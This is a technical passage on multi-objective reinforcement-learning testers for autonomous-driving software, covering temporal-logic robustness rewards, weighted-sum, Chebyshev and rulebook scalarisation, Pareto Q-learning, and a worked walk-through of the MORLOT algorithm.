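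A threshold that nearly every drive crosses inflates the number of joint violations. If 95 of 100 drives break the jerk requirement and 20 break the distance requirement, at least 15 must break both, even if the two requirements are unrelated. The strict thresholds for jerk, speed difference and route completion all carry this risk. To detect it, the tester can first run the vehicle without interference and see which requirements it breaks. Giamattei and colleagues did this before their experiments and confirmed that their driving system completed all three roads without a violation.

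A collision that ends the drive also breaks the route requirement. The tester can separate the two violations by checking whether the car was already too far behind schedule to arrive on time when it crashed. If it was not, the record should show a collision and an interrupted route, without stating whether the car would have arrived on time.

If the two other vehicles stop side by side and block the road, the car is right to wait, but it can look like a failure because it does not complete its route. Wu and colleagues set the route reward to 0 when the car makes no progress, so that the agent has no incentive to block it completely. The agent is then better off making the car crawl. With a cap of 25%, it earns 0.98 if the car advances by 0.5% of its route in one step, but nothing if the car stands still. The exception also applies only to the reward. If the car waits behind a blockage until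 time runs out, the final count still includes a violation because the car has covered less than 100% of its route.

Finally, the reward of 10 is the same whoever causes the crash. On some of the six roads, another vehicle starts behind the car and may run into it. A reward based on distance cannot distinguish this from a crash in which the car drives into someone else.

### Robustness values from temporal logic

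The averaging problem arises because "keep 5 metres away" does not specify how the requirement applies over time. *Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for specifying this. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes how formulas in this language combine simple conditions on a measurement, such as "distance minus 5 is at least 0", using "not", "and" and "until", with time limits where necessary. Other operators, such as "always" and "eventually", can be defined from these.

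Each formula has a *robustness value*. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes it as approximately the amount by which the measurements could change before the formula switched between true and false. The value is positive if the vehicle meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. The main rules for calculating it are:

- for a simple condition, take the margin, such as distance minus 5;
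- for "not", reverse the sign;
- for "and", take the smaller of the two values;
- for "always", take the smallest value in the time interval;
- for "eventually", take the largest value in the time interval.

The requirement that the car must always stay at least 5 metres from other vehicles then has the robustness value

$$\rho = \min_t \left(Dis(t) - 5\right)$$

For the drive in the table above, ρ is 0 − 5 = −5, so the car violated the requirement. The safe steps earlier in the drive cannot cancel out the crash.

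The language can also express requirements that a single threshold cannot. If another car cuts in sharply, the vehicle under test may be less than 5 metres away through no fault of its own. A fairer requirement might give the vehicle 3 seconds to restore the gap whenever it falls below 5 metres, so that the cut-in alone does not count as a failure.

Robustness can also measure joint violations. The statement "the car breaks requirement 1 and requirement 2" has the value min(−ρ₁, −ρ₂), which is positive only if the car breaks both. This minimum corrects the ranking in the earlier example, where an equal-weight sum put signals of (1.0, 0.75) above (0.85, 0.85). Measured as margins over the threshold of 0.8, the first scenario scores −0.05 and the second, which breaks both requirements, scores 0.05. The signals still need normalising, because otherwise which one is smaller may depend on whether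 the tester measures distance in metres or centimetres.

Researchers have used these values as rewards for more than a decade. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Jones, Aksaray and colleagues trained simulated robots in two navigation tasks. Agents that maximised robustness satisfied the formula more often than agents that directly maximised the probability of satisfying it. An agent can judge from a graded value whether it is getting closer to its goal, which it can't do from a yes-or-no signal. MORLOT's reward for traffic-rule violations has the same weakness as a yes-or-no signal, because it is zero until the car breaks a rule. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied the idea to testing by using the robustness value to guide a search for inputs that make a system violate its specification.

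Robustness is computed over a whole drive, but a learning agent needs a reward at each step. Suppose the gap falls to 4 metres in step 4. If the gap was never below 5 metres before, the robustness value drops to −1 and the agent should be rewarded. If the gap had already fallen to 2 metres in step 2, the value was already −3 and does not change. The reward for the same action in the same traffic should therefore depend on earlier events, which the 40-number state does not include.

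Adding the whole history to the state would solve this in theory, but Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that the number of states becomes unmanageable for long and complicated formulas. They instead use an automaton, a simple machine that stores only the information the formula needs. For the 3-second rule, it would have to track whether the gap is currently too small and for how long. The agent receives this information along with the state, so the reward depends only on what the agent can observe. Bozkurt and colleagues report that their agents achieve higher robustness and satisfy specifications more often than agents trained with earlier methods that used robustness as a reward. Because the method trains agents to satisfy a specification, a tester would have to apply it to the negation of each requirement.

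The tester may not need temporal logic for a single "always" requirement, because using the worst step of the drive for the final verdict gives the same answer. Temporal logic is worth the extra work when a requirement involves an order of events or a deadline.

### Avoidable crashes and plausible traffic

A crash reveals a weakness in the driving software only if the car could have avoided it. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes immediately at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop. If an obstacle appears 10 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car cannot avoid hitting it.

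*Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rewards the agent for creating scenarios in which a collision is hard to avoid but still avoidable. The car has a fixed list of possible manoeuvres, such as driving straight on, moving left and moving right. A program checks each manoeuvre for collisions and counts the safe ones. Fewer safe manoeuvres mean a higher risk, but a scenario with none incurs a penalty because the car cannot solve it.

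This measure also detects dangers that distance and time to collision miss. Suppose the car under test needs to move left to avoid a slow vehicle, and the agent adds another car in the left lane. The distance to the nearest vehicle and the time to collision may both stay the same, even though the added car now blocks the move left.

The count measures only how difficult a situation is, so a tester would still need the violation signals to assess how the vehicle under test behaves in it. Poor software may crash even when three safe manoeuvres are available, while good software may succeed with only one. The tester could use the count to discard crashes that no manoeuvre would have prevented.

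A crash that the vehicle could have avoided may still be unrealistic. In *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024) warn that a tester agent trained without regard for realism may produce head-on collisions, cars that reverse into each other, and T-shaped crashes, which are of little use for judging safety on real roads. They trained a model to imitate recorded human drivers on highways and in cities. The agent is rewarded for dangerous behaviour and penalised for departing from what the model would do. The early pedestrian-crossing experiment used a similar penalty.

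Liu and colleagues also learn plausibility from recorded traffic. Their agent builds a scenario through a series of edits, such as adding a vehicle, changing its path or closing part of the road. After each edit, a model trained on that traffic estimates how likely the change is, and the agent loses reward for unlikely ones. The agent receives the risk score only at the end. Very unusual edits can produce extreme likelihood values, so Liu and colleagues normalise the likelihood signal before using it.

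They combine risk and plausibility into one reward, so differences in scale are a problem again. If plausibility is scored from 0 to 1 and a collision earns 10, an equal-weight sum will rank an implausible crash above any realistic near miss.

Another drawback of learned plausibility is that recorded driving data is mostly uneventful, so models trained to reproduce it are poor at generating varied dangerous behaviour (*Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, 2026). When used to assess plausibility, such a model may treat a rare but real mistake, such as a driver braking hard for no visible reason, as implausible. The agent would then learn to avoid some of the situations that the campaign is meant to find.

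A tester can reduce this risk by giving plausibility its own entry in the reward vector and storing the score with each scenario in the archive. Engineers can then sort the crashes by plausibility and decide which unlikely ones to investigate. Unlike the other entries, plausibility should not have a violation threshold, because it describes the traffic the agent created and is not a requirement on the car.

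## Combining violation signals that conflict

Two violation signals conflict when the traffic that raises one tends to lower the other. Suppose the tester agent makes two vehicles drive slowly side by side in front of the car under test. The car falls behind schedule, which helps break the route requirement, but it is too slow to crash hard. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car at 10 km/h has 1/25 of the energy it has at 50 km/h. To cause a hard crash, the agent has to let the car speed up, and the car then makes up lost time.

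Conflicts can also arise when no action open to the car meets every requirement. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo vehicle that met a scooter rider who had fallen into the road. It could not both avoid the rider and stay in its lane, so it swerved. A tester who creates such a situation will probably record a violation, but often of only one requirement. In the paper's own simulations, a car drove straight across a junction while an oncoming vehicle turned left. In one drive, the car failed to yield and crashed. In another, it avoided the crash by swerving out of its lane and off the drivable area.

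Some signals, such as distance and time to collision, usually rise and fall together, so most ways of combining them lead to similar scenarios. The choice of method matters when the agent can increase one signal only by reducing another.

### An example with three policies

Suppose one signal measures how far the car has fallen behind schedule before any crash, and the other measures the energy of an impact. Both run from 0 to 1, and the vehicle breaks a requirement when its signal reaches 0.35. The agent can learn three policies, each of which gives the same result in every drive:

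| Policy | What the traffic does | Delay | Impact | Requirements broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Two vehicles crawl side by side ahead of the car | 1 | 0 | delay |
| Crash | A vehicle cuts in at full speed and brakes hard | 0 | 1 | impact |
| Combined | The traffic holds the car up, lets it speed up, then brakes | 0.4 | 0.4 | both |

No policy here dominates another in the Pareto sense. A tester who wants joint violations needs Combined.

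### A fixed weighted sum

A weighted sum multiplies each signal by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$S(\pi) = \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi}, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Wu and colleagues give every requirement the same weight in their single-reward agent. Several driving benchmarks, including nuPlan and NAVSIM, also use weights to combine collision avoidance, progress and comfort into one score.

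The weighted sum is popular because it is simple and works with standard Q-learning. If every weight is positive, the policy with the highest sum is on the Pareto front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum.

However, a weighted sum can never select Combined. Give delay the weight w and impact the weight 1 − w, where w is any number from 0 to 1. The scores are:

- Block: w
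- Crash: 1 − w
- Combined: 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4

The scores of Block and Crash add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or higher. Combined always scores 0.4 and therefore never comes first. More training or a finer choice of weights cannot change this.

The equal-weight sum ignores the thresholds, so it can rank a moderate result too high or too low. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.8, it ranked a moderate scenario first even though that scenario broke no requirement, while here it ranks a moderate policy lower even though that policy breaks both.

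On a graph of impact against delay, Combined lies below the straight line from Block to Crash. A Pareto front that curves inwards like this is *non-convex*, and weighted sums miss the points on the inward curve. With equal weights, Combined would tie with the other two if it returned (0.5, 0.5) and score highest if it returned (0.6, 0.6).

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested a weighted-sum learner on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem. A submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasures are farther away, so the agent must trade value against time. The version they used has ten best trade-offs on a non-convex front. After training with 11 different pairs of weights, the learner ended with only two of the ten, the nearest treasure and the most distant one.

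A tester can fix the sum by capping each signal at its threshold. Block and Crash then score 0.35 each before weighting, and Combined scores 0.70. But the cap has to apply to each signal's total for the drive, which standard Q-learning cannot handle unless the state includes the rewards collected so far.

### Chebyshev scalarisation

Chebyshev scalarisation compares each policy with an *ideal point* **z**, which combines the best value of every signal even if no policy reaches them all at once. It calculates how far the policy falls short on each signal, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and keeps only the largest result:

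$$C(\pi) = \max_i\ w_i\,\left|z_i - V_i^{\pi}\right|$$

The policy with the smallest C comes first. With an ideal point of (1, 1) and equal weights of 0.5, the example gives:

| Policy | Weighted shortfall in delay | Weighted shortfall in impact | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Crash | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Combined | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Combined wins for any weight on delay between 0.375 and 0.625. *Multi-condition multi-objective optimization using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) explains that varying the weights can reach every point on a Pareto front, whether or not it is convex.

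With equal weights and the same ideal value for both signals, the rule ranks policies by their lower signal. It therefore favors policies whose signals are balanced, without checking whether either signal reaches the threshold for a violation. A policy with signals of (0.34, 0.34) would have a C of 0.33 and rank above both Block and Crash, although it breaks no requirement.

The ideal point can also be hard to set. One option is to optimise each signal separately first, which requires an extra training run per requirement. Another is to update the point during learning. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) does this by using the highest value observed so far for each signal, plus 0.5.

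This kind of estimate can mislead the agent early in a campaign. If the agent has found Block and Combined but not Crash, the highest impact it has observed is 0.4, so its ideal point without the extra 0.5 is (1, 0.4). Block has a C of 0.2 and Combined has 0.3, so Block ranks first. Adding 0.5 to both values of the ideal point does not change the order. Combined ranks first only after the agent discovers Crash. If the tester has scaled the signals from 0 to 1, it is simpler to set the ideal point to the known maximum. This would not work well if one signal included a collision bonus of 10, because the signals' maximum values would no longer be comparable.

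The rule can also produce ties between policies of unequal value. With an ideal point of (1, 1) and equal weights, policies returning (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9) both have a C of 0.3, although the second is better. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) calls a policy *weakly* Pareto optimal if no other policy improves on it in every objective. The first policy can meet this condition even when the second is available. Adding a small weighted sum to the score breaks such ties.

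In Q-learning, the Chebyshev formula is no longer guaranteed to reach every point on the front. The guarantee applies when an algorithm compares complete solutions, but a Q-learner applies the formula to the Q-values in one state at a time, and the largest shortfall in one state may not be the one that matters for the whole drive. In Shah and Jeewa's experiment, the Chebyshev learner ended with three of the ten trade-offs, only one more than the weighted sum. In a larger problem with three objectives, the weighted sum found more solutions than Chebyshev. Both learners also lost good solutions they had found earlier in training. This is less serious for a tester, because the archive keeps a failing scenario even if the agent can no longer reproduce it.

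### Priority orders and rulebooks

People often find it easier to rank requirements than to weight them. Most would put avoiding a pedestrian above staying in lane, but few could say how many lane departures are as bad as one collision. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) turned such rankings into a formal method for nuTonomy's self-driving cars.

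A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a priority order. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a drive violates it, with 0 for full compliance. The order can be partial, so some pairs of rules may have no ranking. Censi and colleagues describe a car that can either hit an obstacle or cross a double line to avoid it. If the collision rule ranks above the line rule, the car crosses the line. They also split the collision rule in two, so that avoiding crashes that are the car's fault takes priority over avoiding crashes that someone else causes. This distinction would be useful to testers whose distance signal is the same for both kinds of crash.

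Censi and colleagues wanted the car to choose the least serious violation, whereas a tester looks for the most serious one. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, adapted rulebooks to *falsification*, the search for inputs that make a system break its specification. Their comparison, written for signals that rise with the violation, is:

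$$x \succeq y \iff \forall i:\ \Big(v_i(y) > v_i(x)\ \Rightarrow\ \exists j \text{ above } i:\ v_j(x) > v_j(y)\Big)$$

Drive x is at least as serious a failure as drive y if, for every requirement that y violates more than x does, x violates some more important requirement more than y does. If no requirement has priority over another, this is the same as Pareto dominance. If the requirements are completely ranked, drives are compared on the most important requirement first and on the next one only if they tie, as in alphabetical order.

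Applied to the raw signals in the example, the rule gives these results:

- If delay ranks above impact, Block comes first.
- If impact ranks above delay, Crash comes first.
- If neither ranks above the other, all three policies stay on the list.

No ordering of the requirements puts Combined first. Ranking every requirement also makes the lower ones almost irrelevant when the signals are continuous, because exact ties are rare. If delay ranks highest, for example, a drive with signals of (0.41, 0) would beat one with (0.40, 1).

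The result changes if the tester first converts each signal to yes or no. Combined then breaks both requirements, while Block and Crash break one each. Whichever requirement is ranked first, Combined ties with the best alternative on that requirement and beats it on the other. The disadvantage, as with any yes-or-no signal, is that a drive with signals of (0.34, 0.34) counts the same as a perfectly safe one.

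### Priority orders in vehicle testing

Viswanadha and colleagues use this yes-or-no version. Their program sets the parameters of a scenario before the drive, such as the speed of another car, and does not intervene while the drive is running, so it is not a tester agent in the sense used here. It works as follows:

1. The program divides the range of each parameter into intervals and tries each interval once.
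2. After each drive, it records which requirements the car broke, and keeps the result if no stored result outranks it.
3. It deletes any stored results that the new one outranks.
4. For the next drive, it picks the interval with the highest score for each parameter. The score is higher for intervals that produced the stored failures and for intervals it has rarely tried.

They tested it with five vehicles that approached a four-way junction together with the car under test. The car had to stay at least 5 metres from each of them, which gave five requirements:

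| How the program treated the five requirements | Broken, one simulation at a time | Broken, five simulations in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| With priorities | 4 | 5 |
| Without priorities | 3 | 4 |

The search found no failures when the requirements were merged into a single objective that counted only drives breaking all five. That yes-or-no signal is the same for a drive that breaks four requirements as for one that breaks none. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the merged version also used a different sampling method. The advantage of having priorities was only one requirement, with a single count for each set-up, so it could be due to chance. The five requirements were all of the same kind, so their order did not reflect a judgement about safety. Priorities may have helped simply because they left fewer results tied at the top, which let the search concentrate on fewer intervals.

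Ranking requirements by priority can work against a search for joint violations when there are more than two requirements. In *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS* (2024), Chang, Xu and colleagues give each rule a weight of $2^m$, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, and add up the weights of the rules that a drive breaks. With five fully ranked rules, the weights are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A drive that breaks only the top rule scores 16, while a drive that breaks the other four scores 15. This scoring suits a tester who cares most about the top rule, but not one who wants as many simultaneous violations as possible. If all rules are ranked equally, each has a weight of 1 and the score is the number of broken rules.

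The earlier method would delete its record of the drive that broke the other four rules once it found the drive that breaks only the top rule. With the new weights, the program adds every failure to a running score for each interval, so the earlier drive still counts.

In the same study, priorities can change during a drive. When a stalled car blocks the lane far ahead, the rule against crossing the centre line ranks first, so the vehicle should not cross too early. When the vehicle gets close, avoiding the stalled car ranks first. Once the vehicle has passed it, the avoidance rule no longer applies.

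*ScenicRules* extends the approach to 19 rules. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to order them, so Chang and colleagues sort them into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules, progress and passenger comfort, and rank the groups. A tester can then adapt the ranking to the situation. For an ambulance on duty, progress might rank above keeping to the correct side of the road.

People chose between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios, and the rulebook's ranking agreed with the majority in about 81% of cases. This is close to the figure for an individual, who typically agrees with the majority in about 84%. In one disagreement, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The rulebook ranked swerving higher because it kept more distance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

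Chang and colleagues then tested a rule-based driving program and a learned one in 227 scenarios, with 30 drives in each. In the 100 ordinary scenarios with a pedestrian, the learned program broke 350 different combinations of rules. In every group of scenarios, it broke each applicable rule at least once, and the rule-based program broke all but one. However, between 77% and 99% of drives broke at least one rule, which suggests that some rules are very easy to break. The experiment did not compare priorities with a weighted sum or a random search, so it shows that priorities can be used with many rules, but not that they find more failures than another method.

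According to Chang and colleagues, most driving benchmarks either have a single objective or combine several without priorities, so there is little other evidence on how well priority orders work in testing.

### Learning a set of policies

A tester can also avoid choosing a rule in advance by having the agent learn several policies, running them all, and keeping the drives that break the right requirements. The simplest way to learn several policies is to train the agent repeatedly with different weights, as Shah and Jeewa did for the weighted sum and for Chebyshev. Other methods learn all the policies in one run.

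*Pareto Q-learning*, which Van Moffaert and Nowé introduced in 2014, is one of these. Instead of a single Q-value for each action in each state, it stores a set of vectors, one for each worthwhile trade-off that the agent could still achieve after the action:

$$\mathcal{Q}(s,a) = \bar{\mathbf{r}}(s,a) \oplus \gamma\, \mathrm{ND}\left(\bigcup_{a'} \mathcal{Q}(s',a')\right)$$

The agent collects the vectors for all actions available in the next state s′, removes the dominated ones (ND), discounts the rest by γ, and adds the average immediate reward **r̄** to each (⊕).

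Suppose the agent's first change brings no reward and leads to a state with four possible next changes, worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.3) on the two violation signals. The agent discards (0.3, 0.3) because (0.4, 0.4) dominates it. With γ at 0.9, the set for the first change is (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.36, 0.36). The agent keeps (0.36, 0.36) because it never adds the two signals together. To reach that target, the agent looks at each step for an action whose set contains what is left of it. One step further back, discounting would reduce the vector to (0.324, 0.324), which is below the threshold of 0.35 even though the drive is the same. The tester should therefore apply thresholds to the undiscounted signals.

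While it learns, the agent still needs a way to choose which action to try. It can compare actions by *hypervolume*, the area or volume between a set of vectors and a fixed reference point. With the reference point at (0, 0), Block and Crash each cover an area of 0, and Combined covers 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. With the reference point at (−1, −1), Block and Crash each cover 2, and Combined covers 1.96. The reference point therefore affects which scenarios the agent explores.

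In Deep Sea Treasure, Pareto Q-learning found nine of the ten trade-offs, and its results settled after about 60,000 steps. The weighted-sum and Chebyshev learners took about 150,000 steps for each of their 11 weight settings. The weighted sum found only two trade-offs but still reached 97% of the true front's hypervolume, so comparing hypervolume alone would have hidden much of this difference.

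Pareto Q-learning needs a table that stores a set of vectors for every pair of state and action, so Shah and Jeewa could not run it on their larger problem. A vehicle tester would have to round positions and speeds coarsely or replace the table with a neural network. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) uses a neural network to try to learn the full set of non-dominated policies. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) looks for the largest gaps in the front found so far and retrains policies near them. In the example, a learner that had found only Block and Crash would have a gap where Combined lies.

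Evidence for these methods comes mainly from standard test problems such as the treasure hunt. Wu and colleagues discussed policy-set methods in their vehicle-testing study but chose Envelope Q-learning, which trains a single network for all weight vectors.

### The convex coverage set

Some methods aim for a smaller set than the Pareto front. A *convex coverage set* contains, for every weight vector, at least one policy with the highest weighted sum:

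$$\forall \mathbf{w}\ \ \exists \pi \in \mathrm{CCS}:\quad \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \ge \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \ \text{ for every policy } \pi'$$

In the example, Block and Crash form a convex coverage set. Block has the highest weighted sum if the weight on delay is at least 0.5, and Crash does otherwise. The Pareto front contains all three policies, but Combined is missing from the convex coverage set because no weights give it the highest sum. A method that learns a policy for every possible weight vector can therefore still miss the only policy that produces joint violations.

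### Average results and individual drives

Leaving out Combined is reasonable if only average results matter. An agent that chooses Block or Crash with equal probability before each drive has average signals of (0.5, 0.5), which dominate Combined's (0.4, 0.4). A mixture of policies in a convex coverage set can always match or beat the averages of any policy outside it. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites a proof that policies that make random choices are enough to reach the Pareto front of average returns when all objectives have the same discount factor.

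However, the mixture does not produce any joint violations:

| Policy | Average signals | Both averages above 0.35 | Joint violations in 100 drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block or Crash at random | (0.5, 0.5) | yes | 0 |
| Combined | (0.4, 0.4) | yes | 100 |

An agent can also produce these averages without choosing at random, by always blocking from half of the starting positions and always crashing from the other half.

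Researchers call the criterion based on averages *scalarised expected returns* and the per-drive criterion *expected scalarised returns*. The Chebyshev rule ranks the policies differently under the two. With equal weights, the mixture has a C of 0.25 when the rule is applied to the averages, which beats Combined's 0.3. When the rule is applied to each drive, the mixture has a C of 0.5 and Combined ranks higher with 0.3. The Chebyshev rule therefore favours joint violations reliably only if the tester applies it to each drive.

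To optimise individual drives under such a rule, the agent needs the rewards it has already collected as part of its input. The decomposition study adds them to the neural network's input, and also uses the Chebyshev rule and an archive of the policies that reached non-dominated results. The extra input adds only one number per requirement to the agent's state. Learning becomes harder, however, because the score for a drive is available only at the end, and the agent must learn which of its earlier changes contributed to it.

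### The cost of adding requirements

A tester who knows the right weights or priorities needs only one training run, however many requirements there are. The cost rises when the tester has to try out different settings or learn all the trade-offs:

| Rule | What the tester may have to cover | 2 requirements | 3 requirements | 5 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Weight settings in steps of 0.1 | 11 | 66 | 1,001 |
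| Chebyshev | The same settings, plus one run per requirement to find the ideal point | 13 | 69 | 1,006 |
| Complete priority order | Possible orders | 2 | 6 | 120 |
| Set of policies | Largest possible front if each signal has ten levels | 10 | 75 | 6,000 |

Using a separate agent for each of 66 weight settings would take 79,200 drives, at the 1,200 drives per agent in Wu and colleagues' study. Many of these drives would be wasted. Shah and Jeewa tried 64 settings on their three-objective problem, and fewer than a quarter led to distinct solutions.

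The Chebyshev rule has another problem when one requirement is almost impossible to break. Suppose five requirements each have a weight of 0.2, and one signal always stays at 0. Its weighted shortfall is 0.2, the highest possible, so C stays at 0.2 and the agent gets no feedback on the other four. A weighted sum would still reward progress on those four. A smoothed Chebyshev rule also lets the smaller shortfalls affect the score. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation problems, the smoothed rule gave the most robust results on strongly non-convex fronts.

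Priority orders take little computation, but the lowest-ranked requirements have little influence when the list is long. With a complete ranking of 19 rules and the doubling weights described above, the top rule counts 262,144 times as much as the bottom one. Grouping the rules reduces this imbalance if rules in the same group rank equally. It also leaves fewer orders to consider, although seven groups can still be ordered in 5,040 ways.

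*Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the front can be extremely large in complex problems, so most methods only approximate it. A tester can reduce the work by focusing on the part of the front where enough signals exceed their thresholds. In the example, that part contains only Combined.

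## Covering many independent requirements with one test budget

A tester who wants one failing scenario per requirement can save the drive in which the vehicle first breaks each requirement, and have the agent target only the requirements that haven't been broken yet. This tester doesn't need compromises between the violation signals.

MORLOT takes this idea from the testing of ordinary software and combines it with Q-learning.

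### The idea from software testing

A program branches at each condition, such as "if the speed is above 50", and a thorough set of tests makes it take every branch at least once. Early search tools looked for a test for one branch at a time. A later approach, which gave a whole set of tests a single score totalled over all branches, worked better.

Panichella, Kifetew and Tonella, in *Reformulating Branch Coverage as a Many-Objective Optimization Problem*, proposed treating each branch as a separate objective instead of adding the scores together. Their algorithm, MOSA, measures how close each candidate test comes to each unreached branch. For the condition above, an input speed of 48 is closer than one of 20. Like other search methods, MOSA builds new tests from the better candidates. When a test reaches a new branch, MOSA archives the test and concentrates on the remaining branches. The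 same researchers' *Automated Test Case Generation as a Many-Objective Optimisation Problem with Dynamic Selection* (2018) calls test generation intrinsically multi-objective because the goal is to cover many targets.

In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (2018), Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues extended the method to driving software. They looked for failures that arise when separate driving functions give conflicting commands, such as when cruise control commands the car to accelerate while pedestrian protection commands it to brake. Because simulations take much longer than ordinary software tests, their algorithm, FITEST, keeps as few candidates as possible, choosing those closest to meeting the remaining objectives. In two versions of an industrial system, it found an average of 5.9 and 7.2 such failures, which the company's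 engineers confirmed were real faults previously unknown to them.

FITEST sets the starting positions, speeds and fog before the drive and then lets the simulation run. MORLOT also changes the surroundings during the drive.

### MORLOT's algorithm

MORLOT has a separate Q-table for each requirement and one shared list of unbroken requirements. Ul Haq and colleagues give the procedure in 17 lines:

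| Line | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Puts every requirement on the list of unbroken requirements |
| 2 | Creates an empty archive |
| 3 | Repeats lines 4 to 16 until the time budget runs out |
| 4–6 | Clears the previous rewards and the record of changes, and resets the simulator for a new drive |
| 7 | Repeats lines 8 to 16 until the drive ends |
| 8 | Observes the state |
| 9 | Chooses a change, either at random or from the Q-table of one unbroken requirement |
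| 10 | Makes the change and receives one reward for each requirement |
| 11 | Updates every Q-table |
| 12 | Adds the state and the change to the record of the drive |
| 13–16 | Checks each requirement and, if the drive has broken it, archives the drive and takes the requirement off the list |
| 17 | Returns the archive and the Q-tables |

Line 9 decides which requirement directs the next change. The agent compares the rewards from the previous change and picks the unbroken requirement with the highest one, which Ul Haq and colleagues regard as the closest to a violation. It then takes the action with the highest value in that requirement's table:

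$$m = \arg\max_{i \in U} r_i, \qquad a = \arg\max_{a'} Q_m(s, a')$$

U is the list of unbroken requirements, $r_i$ is the latest reward for requirement i, and m is the requirement that directs the change. The pseudocode does not specify how to choose the first change of a drive, when there are no previous rewards.

In line 11, the program applies the usual Q-learning update to every table for the same change, using each table's own reward. The pedestrian table can learn from a change the agent made to cause a different collision, because the max term in the update uses the pedestrian table's highest value for the next state, whichever action the agent takes next. One simulated drive therefore trains all six tables.

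If several drives break the same requirement, the archive keeps the shortest. The archive never needs more than one drive per requirement, and one drive can count for several. MORLOT keeps updating the tables for requirements it has already broken, because a tester could reuse those tables on the next version of the driving software. Ul Haq and colleagues left testing this reuse for future work.

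### Three requirements over a few steps

Suppose the vehicle must not hit the car in front, a pedestrian or a traffic sign. Ul Haq and colleagues scale the vehicle's distance to each to between 0 and 1 and use the inverse as the reward. On a 50-metre scale, a gap of 3 metres becomes 0.06 and gives a reward of about 16.7. Without scaling, the reward would be about 0.33.

The agent has made the first change of a drive at random. The scaled distances are now 0.1 to the car in front, 0.25 to the pedestrian and 0.2 to the nearest sign, so the rewards are 10, 4 and 5. The tables contain these invented values for the current state:

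| Q-table | Car in front brakes | Pedestrian turns towards the road | Fog thickens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in front | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The car in front has the highest reward, so the agent uses that table and makes the car brake. The gap halves, and the new rewards are 20, 5 and 5. Suppose the best values in the next state are 10, 5 and 2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, all three tables update their entry for braking:

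- car in front: 6 + 0.1 × (20 + 0.9 × 10 − 6) = 8.3;
- pedestrian: 1 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 5 − 1) = 1.85;
- sign: 1 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 2 − 1) = 1.58.

The campaign might continue as follows, with a random first change in each drive:

| Drive and change | Latest rewards (car, pedestrian, sign) | Unbroken requirements | Table used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive 1, change 2 | 10, 4, 5 | all three | car in front | The gap halves |
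| Drive 1, change 3 | 20, 5, 5 | all three | car in front | The vehicle hits the car in front |
| Drive 2, change 2 | 10, 4, 5 | pedestrian, sign | sign | The vehicle passes closer to a sign |
| Drive 2, change 3 | 9, 8, 10 | pedestrian, sign | sign | The pedestrian happens to come closer |
| Drive 2, change 4 | 8, 12.5, 8 | pedestrian, sign | pedestrian | The vehicle hits the pedestrian |
| Drive 3, change 2 | 10, 4, 5 | sign | sign | No collision |

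In the second drive, the agent ignores the reward of 10 for hitting the car in front because the archive already contains that collision. It uses the sign table because the reward of 5 for the sign is higher than the 4 for the pedestrian, even though the pedestrian turns out to be easier to hit. From the third drive on, the agent uses the sign table to choose every change that is not random. If the vehicle never hits a sign, the rest of the budget produces nothing new.

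The reward of 1,000,000 for a collision has less effect than its size suggests, because the collision also takes the requirement off the list and the agent does not use that requirement's table again in this campaign. If the last entry in the car table was 10, the crash raises it to 10 + 0.1 × (1,000,000 − 10) = 100,009, but the agent never acts on the new value. While a table is in use, its entries reflect only the rewards for getting closer. If getting closer does not lead to a collision, the large reward cannot correct the agent's behavior while it is still searching for one.

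### Several single-objective learners under one rule

MORLOT runs several single-objective Q-learners side by side instead of learning on a vector reward in the usual sense. A selection rule decides which learner controls the next change. No Q-table contains a trade-off between requirements, so the agent does not learn to prefer a change that brings two requirements closer to violation at once. This suits the goal of finding one failure per requirement, but a tester who wants joint violations needs a different method.

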